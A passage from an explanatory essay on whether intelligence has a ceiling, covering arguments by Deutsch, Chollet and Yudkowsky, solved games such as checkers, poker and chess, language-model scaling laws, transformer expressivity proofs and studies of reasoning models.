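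Patel asked why, if everyone has this universal ability, between a fifth and a quarter of American adults scored at the lowest level in a literacy survey. People at that level can't reliably total a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replied that such people differ in their "software", meaning what they have learned and want to learn. Patel then pointed out that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. Deutsch suggested that parents might unconsciously respond to some trait the twins share. This is possible, but nobody has identified such a trait.

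Even if Deutsch is right, his argument doesn't limit performance. He accepts that a brain couldn't solve some travelling-salesman problems within the age of the universe. If a machine could work out in an afternoon what would take a person a thousand years, the two would have the same range in his sense, but the machine would do far better at any task with a deadline. He also guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if somebody could rewire it neuron by neuron. On that view, a smaller brain would be enough for a human mind, so people are nowhere near the limit of what their neurons allow.

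### Chollet's argument from environment and culture

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks the limit lies mostly outside the brain. In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued that a person's surroundings put a "hard limit" on how intelligent they can be. As evidence, he wrote that children who grow up in the wild never fully acquire language, and that a gifted person 10,000 years ago would probably have known a single language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. He added that people with exceptionally high IQs today don't have proportionally exceptional power or achievements.

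*Limits to Learning*, a forum post based on Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, similarly concludes that data limits intelligence in any brain or machine. Henrich describes European explorers who starved where local people lived well, because the locals had inherited generations of knowledge about what to eat and how to prepare it.

In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human brains need culture to develop because evolution could count on every child having other people around. He thinks this shows little about what a mind of another design would need. He also argues that comparing people with one another doesn't reveal much, because their brains are so similar. Einstein's was not 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster. In his view, it would be a mistake to infer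 that humans can't build rockets because the smartest chimpanzees can't.

Chimpanzees also provide some direct evidence. In the 1930s the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, with their baby son, and she never learned to speak. Her vocal tract may have been partly to blame, but later chimpanzees that were taught sign language learned over a hundred signs and little or no grammar. Learning human language therefore takes a human brain as well as a human environment.

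A weaker version of Chollet's argument still seems right. A language model gets much of human culture from its training text, but to learn something nobody has written down, it may have to wait for an experiment. Yudkowsky accepts that such delays matter. He imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but whose computers stay the same, and supposes their field might advance only 50 times faster. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how progress can still speed up greatly when a bottleneck removes most of the gain.

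### Are people already close to the best possible learner?

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, as Gurevich (2024) discusses in *On a measure of intelligence*. In a post quoted by Towell in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, where any improvement is marginal once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. According to Towell, Chollet thinks that people are already close to this ceiling, and that tools can make up for most of a machine's advantages in speed and memory.

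There is a theoretical maximum for learning from a given amount of data, which Genewein and colleagues list among the limits that the AIXI theory describes, but nobody has measured how close people are to it. Towell supports Chollet by citing ARC, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet designed to test this kind of learning, on which people scored about 85% and AI systems scored much lower. That comparison is out of date, because the ARC Prize Foundation has verified a score of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original version. It was already weak evidence, because people could beat the machines of the time without being near the maximum. The newer result doesn't refute Chollet either, because the models learn from far more data than any person could.

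Towell agrees that people learn very efficiently, but argues that they lack other abilities. A person can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Someone can write down 500 variables in a notebook, but must still think about them a few at a time, and may miss a pattern that involves all of them. Towell's example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins by considering interactions among thousands of their parts together. AlphaFold learned from a large archive of protein structures that scientists had already determined, so it is better evidence of a larger capacity than of more efficient learning.

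The neurosurgeon Jeffrey Arle proposes that intelligence approaches a ceiling asymptotically, without ever passing it. People could be near the top or the bottom of such a curve. Showing that they are near the top would require measuring the remaining gap, which nobody has done.

### The case that human level is no natural stopping point

Facing the Intelligence Explosion's *Plenty of Room Above Us* argues that human ability is an accident of evolution, shaped by constraints such as slow neurons and the size of skull that fits through a birth canal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom adds that people are probably close to the minimum intelligence needed for a technological civilisation, because they built one soon after they became able to. That took a few hundred thousand years, which is short by the standards of evolution. It would be a strange coincidence if this minimum were also the maximum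 that physics allows, though this argument rests on plausibility rather than measurement.

Yudkowsky also draws evidence from fossils. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so larger brains would have spread only if their benefits outweighed their energy demands. He infers from the steady growth of our ancestors' brains, together with population genetics, that the returns on additional brain tissue were increasing. But if cooking made calories easier to obtain, brains could have grown even while those returns were falling. Herculano-Houzel's explanation therefore weakens this inference, although it also suggests that growth slowed for lack of food and not because a larger brain would have been useless.

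In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more quantitative argument about speed. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while they put a neuron's maximum at about a hundred signals a second. Even if it took a thousand switches in a row to do the work of one neural signal, a machine running at a billion switches a second could do the work of a million signals a second, 10,000 times the neuron's maximum. If it otherwise thought like a person, it would do a year's thinking in under an hour.

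Some neurons can fire several hundred times a second, which would make the machine's speed advantage a few times smaller. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a larger uncertainty about how much computation it takes to determine whether a neuron should fire. They would be surprised if this took well over a thousand sequential steps, but there is no agreed figure. The comparison of switching speeds is solid and makes a large speed advantage likely, but it doesn't show that a machine's ideas would be any better than a person's.

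Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI would level off at or near human intelligence. They point out that computers can run faster on better hardware, hold far more in working memory and read several books in seconds. Programs can also be copied along with everything they have learned, whereas every child has to learn from the beginning. We can already observe these advantages in today's computers, but how much they add to intelligence is less certain. Neil Lawrence, whom they cite, argues that people form deep, abstract ideas because they can take in and communicate so little, and that machines without this limit may never learn to do the same.

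Genewein and colleagues also qualify their conclusion, saying it applies at least to groups of AI systems. A thousand copies of a program only as intelligent as one person could divide up a problem, work day and night, and share what each had learned. Together they might outperform any individual, even if no single program ever exceeded human level.

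## Games and other tasks where the best possible performance is known

In a few games we can measure how far people are from perfect play, though nobody can measure how far they are from the best possible mind. Researchers have used computers to find perfect play in checkers, in one form of poker and probably in Othello. Perfect play must exist in chess and Go too, but nobody knows how much better it is than the play of today's programs.

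### Checkers

Checkers, or draughts on an 8 × 8 board, has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved that the game is a draw if neither player makes a mistake.

They worked from both ends of the game. Their program began with positions with one piece, where the result is obvious, then moved on to two pieces, three pieces and so on. A position is a win if any move leads to a position the opponent has lost, and a loss if every move leads to a position the opponent has won. By 2005 the program had worked out the result of perfect play for all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. A second program searched forwards from the start of the game until it reached positions in this database.

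The forward search could skip most positions because proving that Black can avoid losing requires only one good reply to each of White's moves. If players have ten options on each turn and a game lasts ten turns, there are ten billion possible games, but in the best case the search needs to check only about 100,000 of them. For checkers, the forward search covered only about 10¹⁴ positions, or one in five million.

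The computation ran on dozens of computers for years, so it could have contained errors. Schaeffer and colleagues checked all the results for consistency, and others independently verified parts of them. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers Solved*, players had also long suspected that the game was a draw because their own games so often ended in one.

The best humans already played close to this ceiling. Marion Tinsley, the strongest player in history, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. His opponents must have missed some of his mistakes, but a perfect player could have improved very little on his record.

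### Othello

*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) claims that Othello is also a draw. Takizawa modified a strong Othello program and used it to find the result of 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, chosen so that together they would settle the whole game. The program searched 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions, roughly one in seven billion of the game's approximately 10²⁸ possible positions.

The claim rests on a preprint by a single author, though he published his programs and raw results for others to check. He concedes that his solution barely meets the usual standard, because the program still needs a lot of computation to choose a move in some positions.

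It also guarantees only that the program never loses. If an opponent blunders, the program may miss the chance to win. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) proposes a stricter standard that requires the program to play correctly in every position that can be reached when at least one player has made no mistakes. So far, Othello on a 6 × 6 board has been solved to this standard.

### Poker

In poker, players can't see each other's cards, and someone who always bets on good hands and folds bad ones is easy to beat. A perfect player has to bluff at random, with exactly the right frequency. They can still lose a hand through bad luck, but they won't lose on average as long as the players take turns as dealer.

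*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes Cepheus, a program first announced in 2015 that comes very close to the best possible play. The game has two players and fixed bet sizes, with about 3 × 10¹⁴ situations in which a player must act. Cepheus learned by playing against itself. After each round it calculated, for every decision, how much more it would have won by acting differently, then chose the more profitable actions more often. The training took 68 days on 4,800 processor cores.

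The best possible strategy against the poker program Cepheus would win an average of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which measures how far Cepheus was from perfect play. The big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes. A player who folds every hand loses an average of 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

They call the game "essentially" solved because nobody could detect so small a flaw in a lifetime of play. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would complete about 61 million hands. Luck changes the result of a single hand by about five big blinds, so it would change the lifetime average by about 5/√61,000,000, or 0.64 thousandths of a big blind per hand. To be 95% confident that an advantage was real, the player would need to win 1.64 times that amount, or about 1.05 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

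People were much further from the ceiling than this. Thousands of them played Cepheus online, and even the best fifth of the regular players lost 87 thousandths per hand. Professionals aim to win about 50 from a weaker opponent, though the online players may not have been professionals.

Older programs had seemed closer to perfect than they were. One from 2009 lost only 19 thousandths per hand to Cepheus, less than any of its predecessors. But a strategy designed to exploit its weaknesses would have won 441 thousandths per hand, more than against any other program tested. A program's results against ordinary opponents can therefore be a poor guide to how far it is from perfect play.

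### How close chess engines are to perfect play

In 1913 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo showed that in finite games like chess, with no luck or hidden information, either one side can force a win or both can force at least a draw. Chess has between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, roughly the square of the number in checkers, and nobody has solved it. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) proves that a version on a 5 × 5 board is a draw under perfect play, and most experts expect the full game to be a draw too.

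The draw rate between top engines depends heavily on how their games begin. It is close to 100% from the normal starting position with plenty of time to think, according to *Frequently Asked Questions*, by the developers of the leading engine, Stockfish. In the 2026 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, however, only 36 of the 100 games were draws, while Stockfish won 41 and lost 23, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Each of the two finals Stockfish won in 2019 had 81 draws.

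This fall comes from a change in how games start, not from weaker play. As the African Chess Confederation explains, the engines became so good that organisers had to start games from positions that strongly favour one side, with the two engines taking turns to play the favoured side.

Extra computation still helps, but each addition helps less. Engine strength is measured in *Elo* points, which depend on results against other players. A player rated 100 points above another should score about 64%, counting a draw as half a win. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) found that among chess programs from 1957 to 2019, ten times the computing power was associated with 242 more points, or about 73 per doubling.

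That average combines gains that shrink as thinking time increases. In rebel13.nl's *Experiments*, a hobbyist had Stockfish 9 play against a copy of itself with twice as much time. The extra time was worth 109 points when the copy with less time had 15 seconds for 40 moves, 83 when it had a minute and 45 when it had 20 minutes. The last figure comes from only 100 games and could easily be wrong by 40 points, but the first two show the same trend. Newer engines also gain less from extra time. In *Useful data*, a collection of tests by Stockfish's developers, a 20% difference in thinking time was worth 38 points to Stockfish 7 and about 25 to Stockfish 15.

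Diminishing returns alone can't show where the limit on performance is. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program that learned by playing itself and almost stopped improving about 400 rating points below the strongest settings of Stockfish 13. Without a stronger engine for comparison, its designers might have thought it was close to the best possible play.

### Why ratings rise while results barely change

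Suppose each new version of an engine plays 100 games against the previous one, winning 14 and drawing the other 86. Its score of 57% is worth about 49 rating points, so after ten such versions the rating has risen by about 490 points, even though most of the games were draws. If chess is a draw with perfect play, this rise can't go on forever, because each win requires a mistake by the loser and the gains shrink to zero as the mistakes disappear.

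The size of a gain also depends on the test. *Useful data* reports matches between Stockfish 14 (2021) and Stockfish 17 (2024). Each engine had a minute plus 0.6 seconds per move, and they played two games from each opening, swapping sides. From fairly balanced openings, Stockfish 17 came out ahead in 38% of the pairs and behind in 0.4%, a difference of 72 points. From openings that favoured one side, it came out ahead in 85%, a difference of 164 points. The difference was smaller from balanced openings because they gave Stockfish 14 more chances to draw.

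In the faster games, the difference from balanced openings was larger, at 108 points. Measured in computation, however, the newer engine's advantage was greater in the slower games. Stockfish 14 needed about 16 times as much time as Stockfish 17 to play equally well in those games, compared with about six times as much in the fast ones. The results were closer in the slower games because both engines made fewer losing mistakes.

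For the same reason, a flat rating is weak evidence of a ceiling. The Computer Chess Index (2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3,627 in long games, the same as the previous version. It gained 29 points in short games and 19 in very long ones.

### What endgame tablebases show about errors

Perfect play in chess is known when seven or fewer pieces remain. Researchers have worked backwards from the end of the game, as in checkers, and stored the results in *tablebases*. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) used them to test two leading engines on millions of positions with three to five pieces.

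Sadmine and colleagues first made the two chess engines choose a move from their neural networks alone, without looking ahead. Both gave up a win or a draw in between 1% and 2% of positions. Some endings were much harder, and with a king, bishop and knight against a king and pawn, Stockfish made a losing move in 7.5% of the drawn positions. The engines made far fewer mistakes when they could examine up to 400 positions before moving. Both were set to a strength of 2,850 points, well below their best, so these error rates don't apply to tournament play.

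At full strength, Stockfish now makes very few endgame mistakes that change the result. According to *Useful data*, access to tablebases with up to six pieces added about 16 rating points to Stockfish 11 in fast games but only 2.7 to Stockfish 15. This doesn't show that Stockfish plays nearly perfectly with all 32 pieces on the board, where no tablebase exists to check its moves.

### Go programs that lose to simple tricks

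Go programs have far surpassed human players. Around the start of 2017, a version of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. Later that year its successor, AlphaGo Zero, won all 100 games against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. In 2018 Tencent's program Fine Art beat Ke Jie, one of the best players in the world, after giving him a two-stone head start.

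*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) gives evidence that superhuman Go programs were not close to perfect. It describes programs trained to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, even though they did not play Go well. In the most successful attack, the opponent lets KataGo build a ring of stones and then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones.

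Human experts can learn the attack and use it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs that the attackers had never trained against. KataGo stayed vulnerable after extra training meant to defend it.

KataGo's losses show that it played far below the best possible level. Under the usual scoring, which gives White a bonus that includes half a point, Go has no draws, so one colour must be able to force a win. A perfect player that alternated colours would win at least half its games against any opponent, while KataGo won fewer than 3%. The best Go programs can beat every person who plays normally and still make mistakes that an amateur would notice.

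### Closed and open-ended tasks

All these games are *closed* tasks, meaning that their rules alone determine the legal moves and the best possible score. Rubik's Cube is another closed task. In 2010, researchers proved that every position can be solved in 20 moves or fewer and that some need all 20, so no machine will ever do better in the worst case. Benchmarks with a fixed list of questions also have a highest possible score.

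The best human players come much closer to perfect play in some games than in others. In noughts and crosses a careful child can play perfectly, and in checkers Tinsley came close. In chess the gap is large. The hobbyist behind rebel13.nl made Stockfish 11 start without one of its knights, and it still played about as well as engines rated 2,700. Most grandmasters are rated lower, although *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) warns that ratings from different groups of players are not directly comparable. Chess engines kept improving for decades after they passed the best human players, so the human level was not a natural stopping point in chess.

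Even in a closed game, the best possible result depends on the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random breaks even on average against anyone, but a player who notices that an opponent plays rock too often will do better. Cepheus has the same weakness as the random player, because its strategy protects it against every opponent but doesn't adapt to a particular opponent's mistakes. A machine could therefore win more than Cepheus does against ordinary people, even though it could gain almost nothing against Cepheus itself.

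Medicine, engineering and mathematics are *open-ended*, meaning that nobody can list all the possible moves and there is no agreed best result. A single question within them may be closed, such as the shortest tour of Sweden, but answering one question often raises others that nobody had thought to ask. The ceiling in a game doesn't limit such work. Schaeffer and colleagues worked backwards from the end of checkers, but nobody can do the same for science, so the evidence for these tasks has to come from how performance changes as machines get more computation and data.

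## Scaling experiments and the limits of present model designs

In a *scaling experiment*, researchers train many versions of an AI system, from small to large, and measure how performance changes with size, data and computation. They fit a curve to the results and use it to predict how a larger system would perform. The best-known curve levels off at a floor, which is the closest thing to a measured limit in AI research. Researchers have also claimed limits for particular designs and training methods, but others have disputed most of these claims.

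### The Chinchilla experiment

A language model predicts the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a text. Training adjusts the model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that it gives the correct tokens higher probabilities. The *loss* measures how bad the predictions are. If the model gives the correct token a probability of *p*, the loss on that token is −ln *p*, so a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0 and a probability of ½ gives 0.69. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text.

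Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, so at a fixed budget a model twice the size can be trained on only half as much text. At each of nine budgets they trained models of different sizes, and the loss was lowest at an intermediate size. They concluded that when a model's size doubles, the amount of training text should double too.

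They also fitted a single formula to all the final losses:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

The fitted constants were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4 and *B* = 410.7. The term with *N* is the loss from the model's limited size, and the term with *D* is the loss from its limited training text. *E* is the *irreducible loss*, the prediction error that would remain with unlimited model size and training text, according to the formula.

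Hoffmann and colleagues then trained a larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 for Chinchilla, or about 1.94 when the terms are added before rounding. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had used a similar amount of computation to train 280 billion parameters on only 300 billion tokens, which gives 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25, or 1.99. Chinchilla also did better on other tests. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, over seven points more than Gopher.

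The formula implies steeply diminishing returns. A model with a hundred times Chinchilla's parameters, trained on a hundred times as much text, would take 10,000 times as much computation, and its predicted loss would be 1.75, less than 10% lower. According to the formula, no further increase in parameters or text could bring the loss below 1.69. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) points out that at large enough computing budgets, *E* makes up so much of the predicted loss that the formula no longer helps anyone choose between ways of training.

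### Why the floor is not an observed limit

Nobody has seen a model reach the loss floor. Researchers estimate the floor by extending a curve beyond the data, and a better fit has already changed the estimate.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the coloured dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They got a floor of 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, instead of 1.69. The original fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents had made the published version worse. With the new constants, Chinchilla's loss is 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, or about 1.97. The two versions predict losses that differ by less than 2%, but Chinchilla is 0.25 above the floor in the original and 0.16 above it in the refit. Refitting the formula therefore removed more than a third of the apparent room for improvement.

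The estimated floor also depends on which kind of curve researchers fit. A scaling law that OpenAI published in 2020 had no constant term, so its predicted loss fell towards zero. Three models, each trained with ten times the computation of the one before, might have losses of 3.00, 2.50 and 2.09. A curve fitted to the first two predicts 2.08 for the third if it falls towards zero and 2.10 if it levels off at 0.5, so a measurement error of 0.01 would hide the difference. The 2020 law also implied that models should grow much faster than their training text. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces the disagreement with Chinchilla mainly to the 2020 study's smaller models and its different way of counting parameters.

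Even with perfect data, the constant would measure something about text. A record of fair coin tosses has an irreducible loss of 0.69 per toss, because no predictor, however intelligent, can do better than ½. Text is similar to a lesser degree, since "My sister's name is" can continue in many ways. In general, the loss is the sum of two parts:

loss = unpredictability of the text + the model's own error

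Mathematicians call the unpredictability *entropy*. The model's error can't be negative, so the entropy can't be higher than the measured loss. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses this upper bound to study text. The loss can't show that the entropy is at least 1.69, or at least any other value. Direct estimates don't establish a minimum either, because they converge extremely slowly as the text gets longer, according to *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026).

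Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, therefore used possible floors ranging from 0.26 to 0.33 per byte of text (roughly one character). They also found that the rate of improvement varies between families of models. With the same assumed floor, a tenfold increase in size removes about 36% of the loss above the floor in one family and 51% in another. The exponents that describe this rate are therefore not fixed, and Hoffmann and colleagues themselves urged designers to look for better ones.

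If somebody found the true entropy of human text, it would be a task ceiling for predicting that text. It would limit every machine, but only at a task that people are bad at. Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even small models beat the people tested. Reaching the ceiling may also require a great deal of intelligence. To predict the last line of a difficult calculation as well as possible, a model would have to do the calculation.

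### Ceilings that depend on the task

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, extends this idea to other tasks. He defines a task's "reliability ceiling" as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can remove:

*R** = *I*(*X*; *Y*)/*H*(*Y*)

*X* is the input, *Y* is the desired output, *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output before seeing the input, and *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the amount by which the input reduces that uncertainty. In arithmetic the question determines the answer, so *R** is 1. A doctor who has only half the test results faces a lower ceiling, but ordering the other tests would raise it. Majumdar argues that in creative writing some of the gap is permanent because the right output depends on taste.

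The mathematics limits how well any machine can guess a particular output from incomplete information, but not how good its output can be. A writer given the prompt "a story about a lighthouse" can't guess which story an editor has in mind, but could still write a better one. Majumdar also compares benchmarks and finds that top scores in writing have bunched together well below the maximum, while on nearly all the mathematics tests where scores have bunched, they are close to 100%. This fits his theory, though it would also happen if the people or programs marking the writing disagreed.

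### How loss relates to ability

Most people care about what a model can do, and that can change a lot while the model's average loss barely changes. Suppose one token in every thousand requires careful reasoning, and a model improves from a 50% chance of predicting it correctly to near certainty. Its loss on that token falls by 0.69, but its average loss falls by only 0.0007, so the loss curve could look flat despite a big improvement in reasoning.

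Loss is still a good indicator of ability among models trained on the same text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on an earlier finding that models with equal loss on the same data have similar abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. But ability doesn't necessarily rise smoothly as loss falls. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance sometimes got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly or showed no clear trend.

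The text used to measure loss can reverse a comparison between training collections. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that one collection looked better than another for a question-answering task when they measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that models trained with the same amount of computation on different text can perform differently. Forecasting task performance is still difficult, according to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026).

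Poor tuning can also look like a limit. Before training, researchers choose *hyperparameters*, such as how far to adjust the model after each batch of text. In 2026 experiments with tiny models, Lourie and colleagues found no visible scaling law when they tried four combinations of these settings at each size, but found an accurate one when they tried 256. A disappointing result from a larger model may therefore mean only that the smaller models had better settings.

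Genewein and colleagues describe scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range, but note that simple ones are known to break down in some cases. The AI researcher Yann LeCun doubts that larger language models alone will reach human-level intelligence. But a Transformer news article that quotes him, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, reports little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working.

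### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Some limits on present designs come from proofs rather than fitted curves. A *transformer* passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all the tokens at once. This suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains that it also limits a model that must answer immediately to as many steps in a row as it has layers.

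One problem is to decide, from a list of one-way streets, whether anyone can drive from one junction to another. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) report in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that standard transformers can't solve this for inputs of every length if they answer immediately, even with ideal parameters. This is because a *threshold circuit* of fixed depth can do anything such a transformer can. These circuits consist of simple logic gates, including one that outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Most computer scientists believe that no such circuit of practical size can solve the street problem, but nobody has proved it. The result therefore depends on another hardness assumption as well as a theorem about transformers.

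Making each layer larger hardly helps. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that the width would probably have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input's length. Adding layers works much better, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of that length. If one layer finds every route of two streets, the next joins these into routes of four, and the next into routes of eight, then twenty layers can cover routes of about a million streets. A model with a fixed number of layers still fails on long enough inputs, but perhaps only on inputs much longer than anyone needs.

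The model can also write down intermediate steps and read them back before it answers, a method known as *chain of thought*. Each new token requires another pass through all the layers, so the number of steps in a row is no longer fixed. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out what this adds for an input of *n* tokens, under standard assumptions about complexity:

| Intermediate steps | What the transformer can do |
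|---|---|
| None | Only what threshold circuits of fixed depth can do |
| About log *n* | At most slightly more, and still not the street problem |
| About *n* | Follow any machine with a fixed number of internal states, such as a ticket barrier |
| About *n*² | Solve the street problem |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Solve every problem in P, and no others |

With enough intermediate steps, a transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Intermediate steps thus remove the original limit, and the limits that remain also apply to ordinary computers.

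These proofs are about what a transformer could do with the right parameters, which training might not find. Some also assume idealised forms of attention, which lets each token draw on the others, and of the step that rescales numbers between layers. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, warn that such small choices can change the results significantly. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a polynomial number of passes through a large model may be far too many in practice. A model can instead run the same layers repeatedly without writing any words, and *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports that this has theoretical advantages over written steps in some cases.

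If the conjectures hold, the limit is real, but it applies only to one architecture when it answers without writing intermediate steps. Most modern language models already write such steps.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

A model that could in principle carry out a long calculation may still make mistakes in it. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested this on models trained to reason step by step, including versions of Claude, DeepSeek and OpenAI's o3-mini. They gave the models four kinds of puzzle that they could make gradually harder.

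One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A tower of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 and ten take 1,023. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones, but beyond a certain size both kinds failed every time. None of them could solve the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi made little difference.

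Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he wrote with Claude and has since described as a joke containing mistakes. Two of its objections still deserve attention. The first is that the models had to list every move and could write only about 64,000 tokens. If a move takes ten tokens, a 13-disk solution takes about 82,000, so the models could not have completed any puzzle with 13 or more disks. But a ten-disk solution would take only about 10,000, so the length limit doesn't explain why accuracy had already collapsed by that size.

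The other objection is that the Apple group marked models as failing puzzles that have no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated both tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When they used only river puzzles that had solutions, the models succeeded with over 100 pairs. With a large enough boat, the pairs can cross by repeating a simple pattern, so these puzzles are long but not especially hard. In the Tower of Hanoi, models still failed at around eight disks when they had to give only a few moves at a time, so output length was only part of the problem.

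A small, constant error rate can cause a sudden collapse even if the model hasn't met a special barrier. A model that gets 99% of moves right and never corrects a mistake has a 73% chance of completing the puzzle with five disks, 8% with eight and about one in 29,000 with ten. The Apple group reported that Claude's first error in the ten-disk puzzle often came after around 100 moves, which roughly fits this error rate.

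If small errors are the cause, checking each move should help, and Meyerson and colleagues (2025) showed that it does. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, they split a 20-disk puzzle into 1,048,575 moves, asked a small language model for each move several times and took a vote. The system finished without a mistake. The researchers had supplied the strategy, so this is evidence that language models can follow a long procedure reliably, not that they can discover one. It does show that the collapse was a limit of particular models working alone, except in the unsolvable river puzzles, where the test was at fault.

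### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Developers train reasoning models with *reinforcement learning*. The model tries a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This might teach the model to solve new kinds of problems, or only make it better at finding solutions it could already produce occasionally.

Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared trained models with their *base models*, the versions from before reinforcement learning, and counted a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts was correct. If the chance of success on one attempt is *p*, the chance of at least one success is

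1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, as expected, but the base models did better with tens or hundreds. Even a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it within 256 attempts. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes models more efficient without extending the range of problems they can solve. Training a small model on a stronger model's worked solutions did extend that range.

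Lucky guesses could explain part of this. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions and found valid reasoning for most of the hard problems they checked. Wen and colleagues (2025) used another language model to check that the reasoning was correct as well as the answer. In their tests, the trained models stayed ahead even with many attempts.

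Longer training may also change the result. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for over 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems. On some tasks the base model failed no matter how many attempts it was given, while the trained model succeeded nearly every time. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) also found such gains, but found that models usually lose more correct solutions in training than they gain.

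Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) offer a way to reconcile these results. They built artificial reasoning problems to control exactly what a model had already learned. Reinforcement learning added new abilities when the problems were slightly too hard for the base model, but not when they were already easy or far out of reach. The lack of gains on the hardest problems makes sense, since a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from.

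Yue and colleagues measured which problems a model can solve within a few hundred attempts, so the boundary they found is a resource limit. A language model gives every possible token some probability. Unless the software cuts off the unlikely ones, a base model with unlimited attempts would eventually write the solution to any problem that has one. But a solution with a one-in-a-billion chance is out of reach for most purposes, and training that made it likely would be as useful as a new ability.

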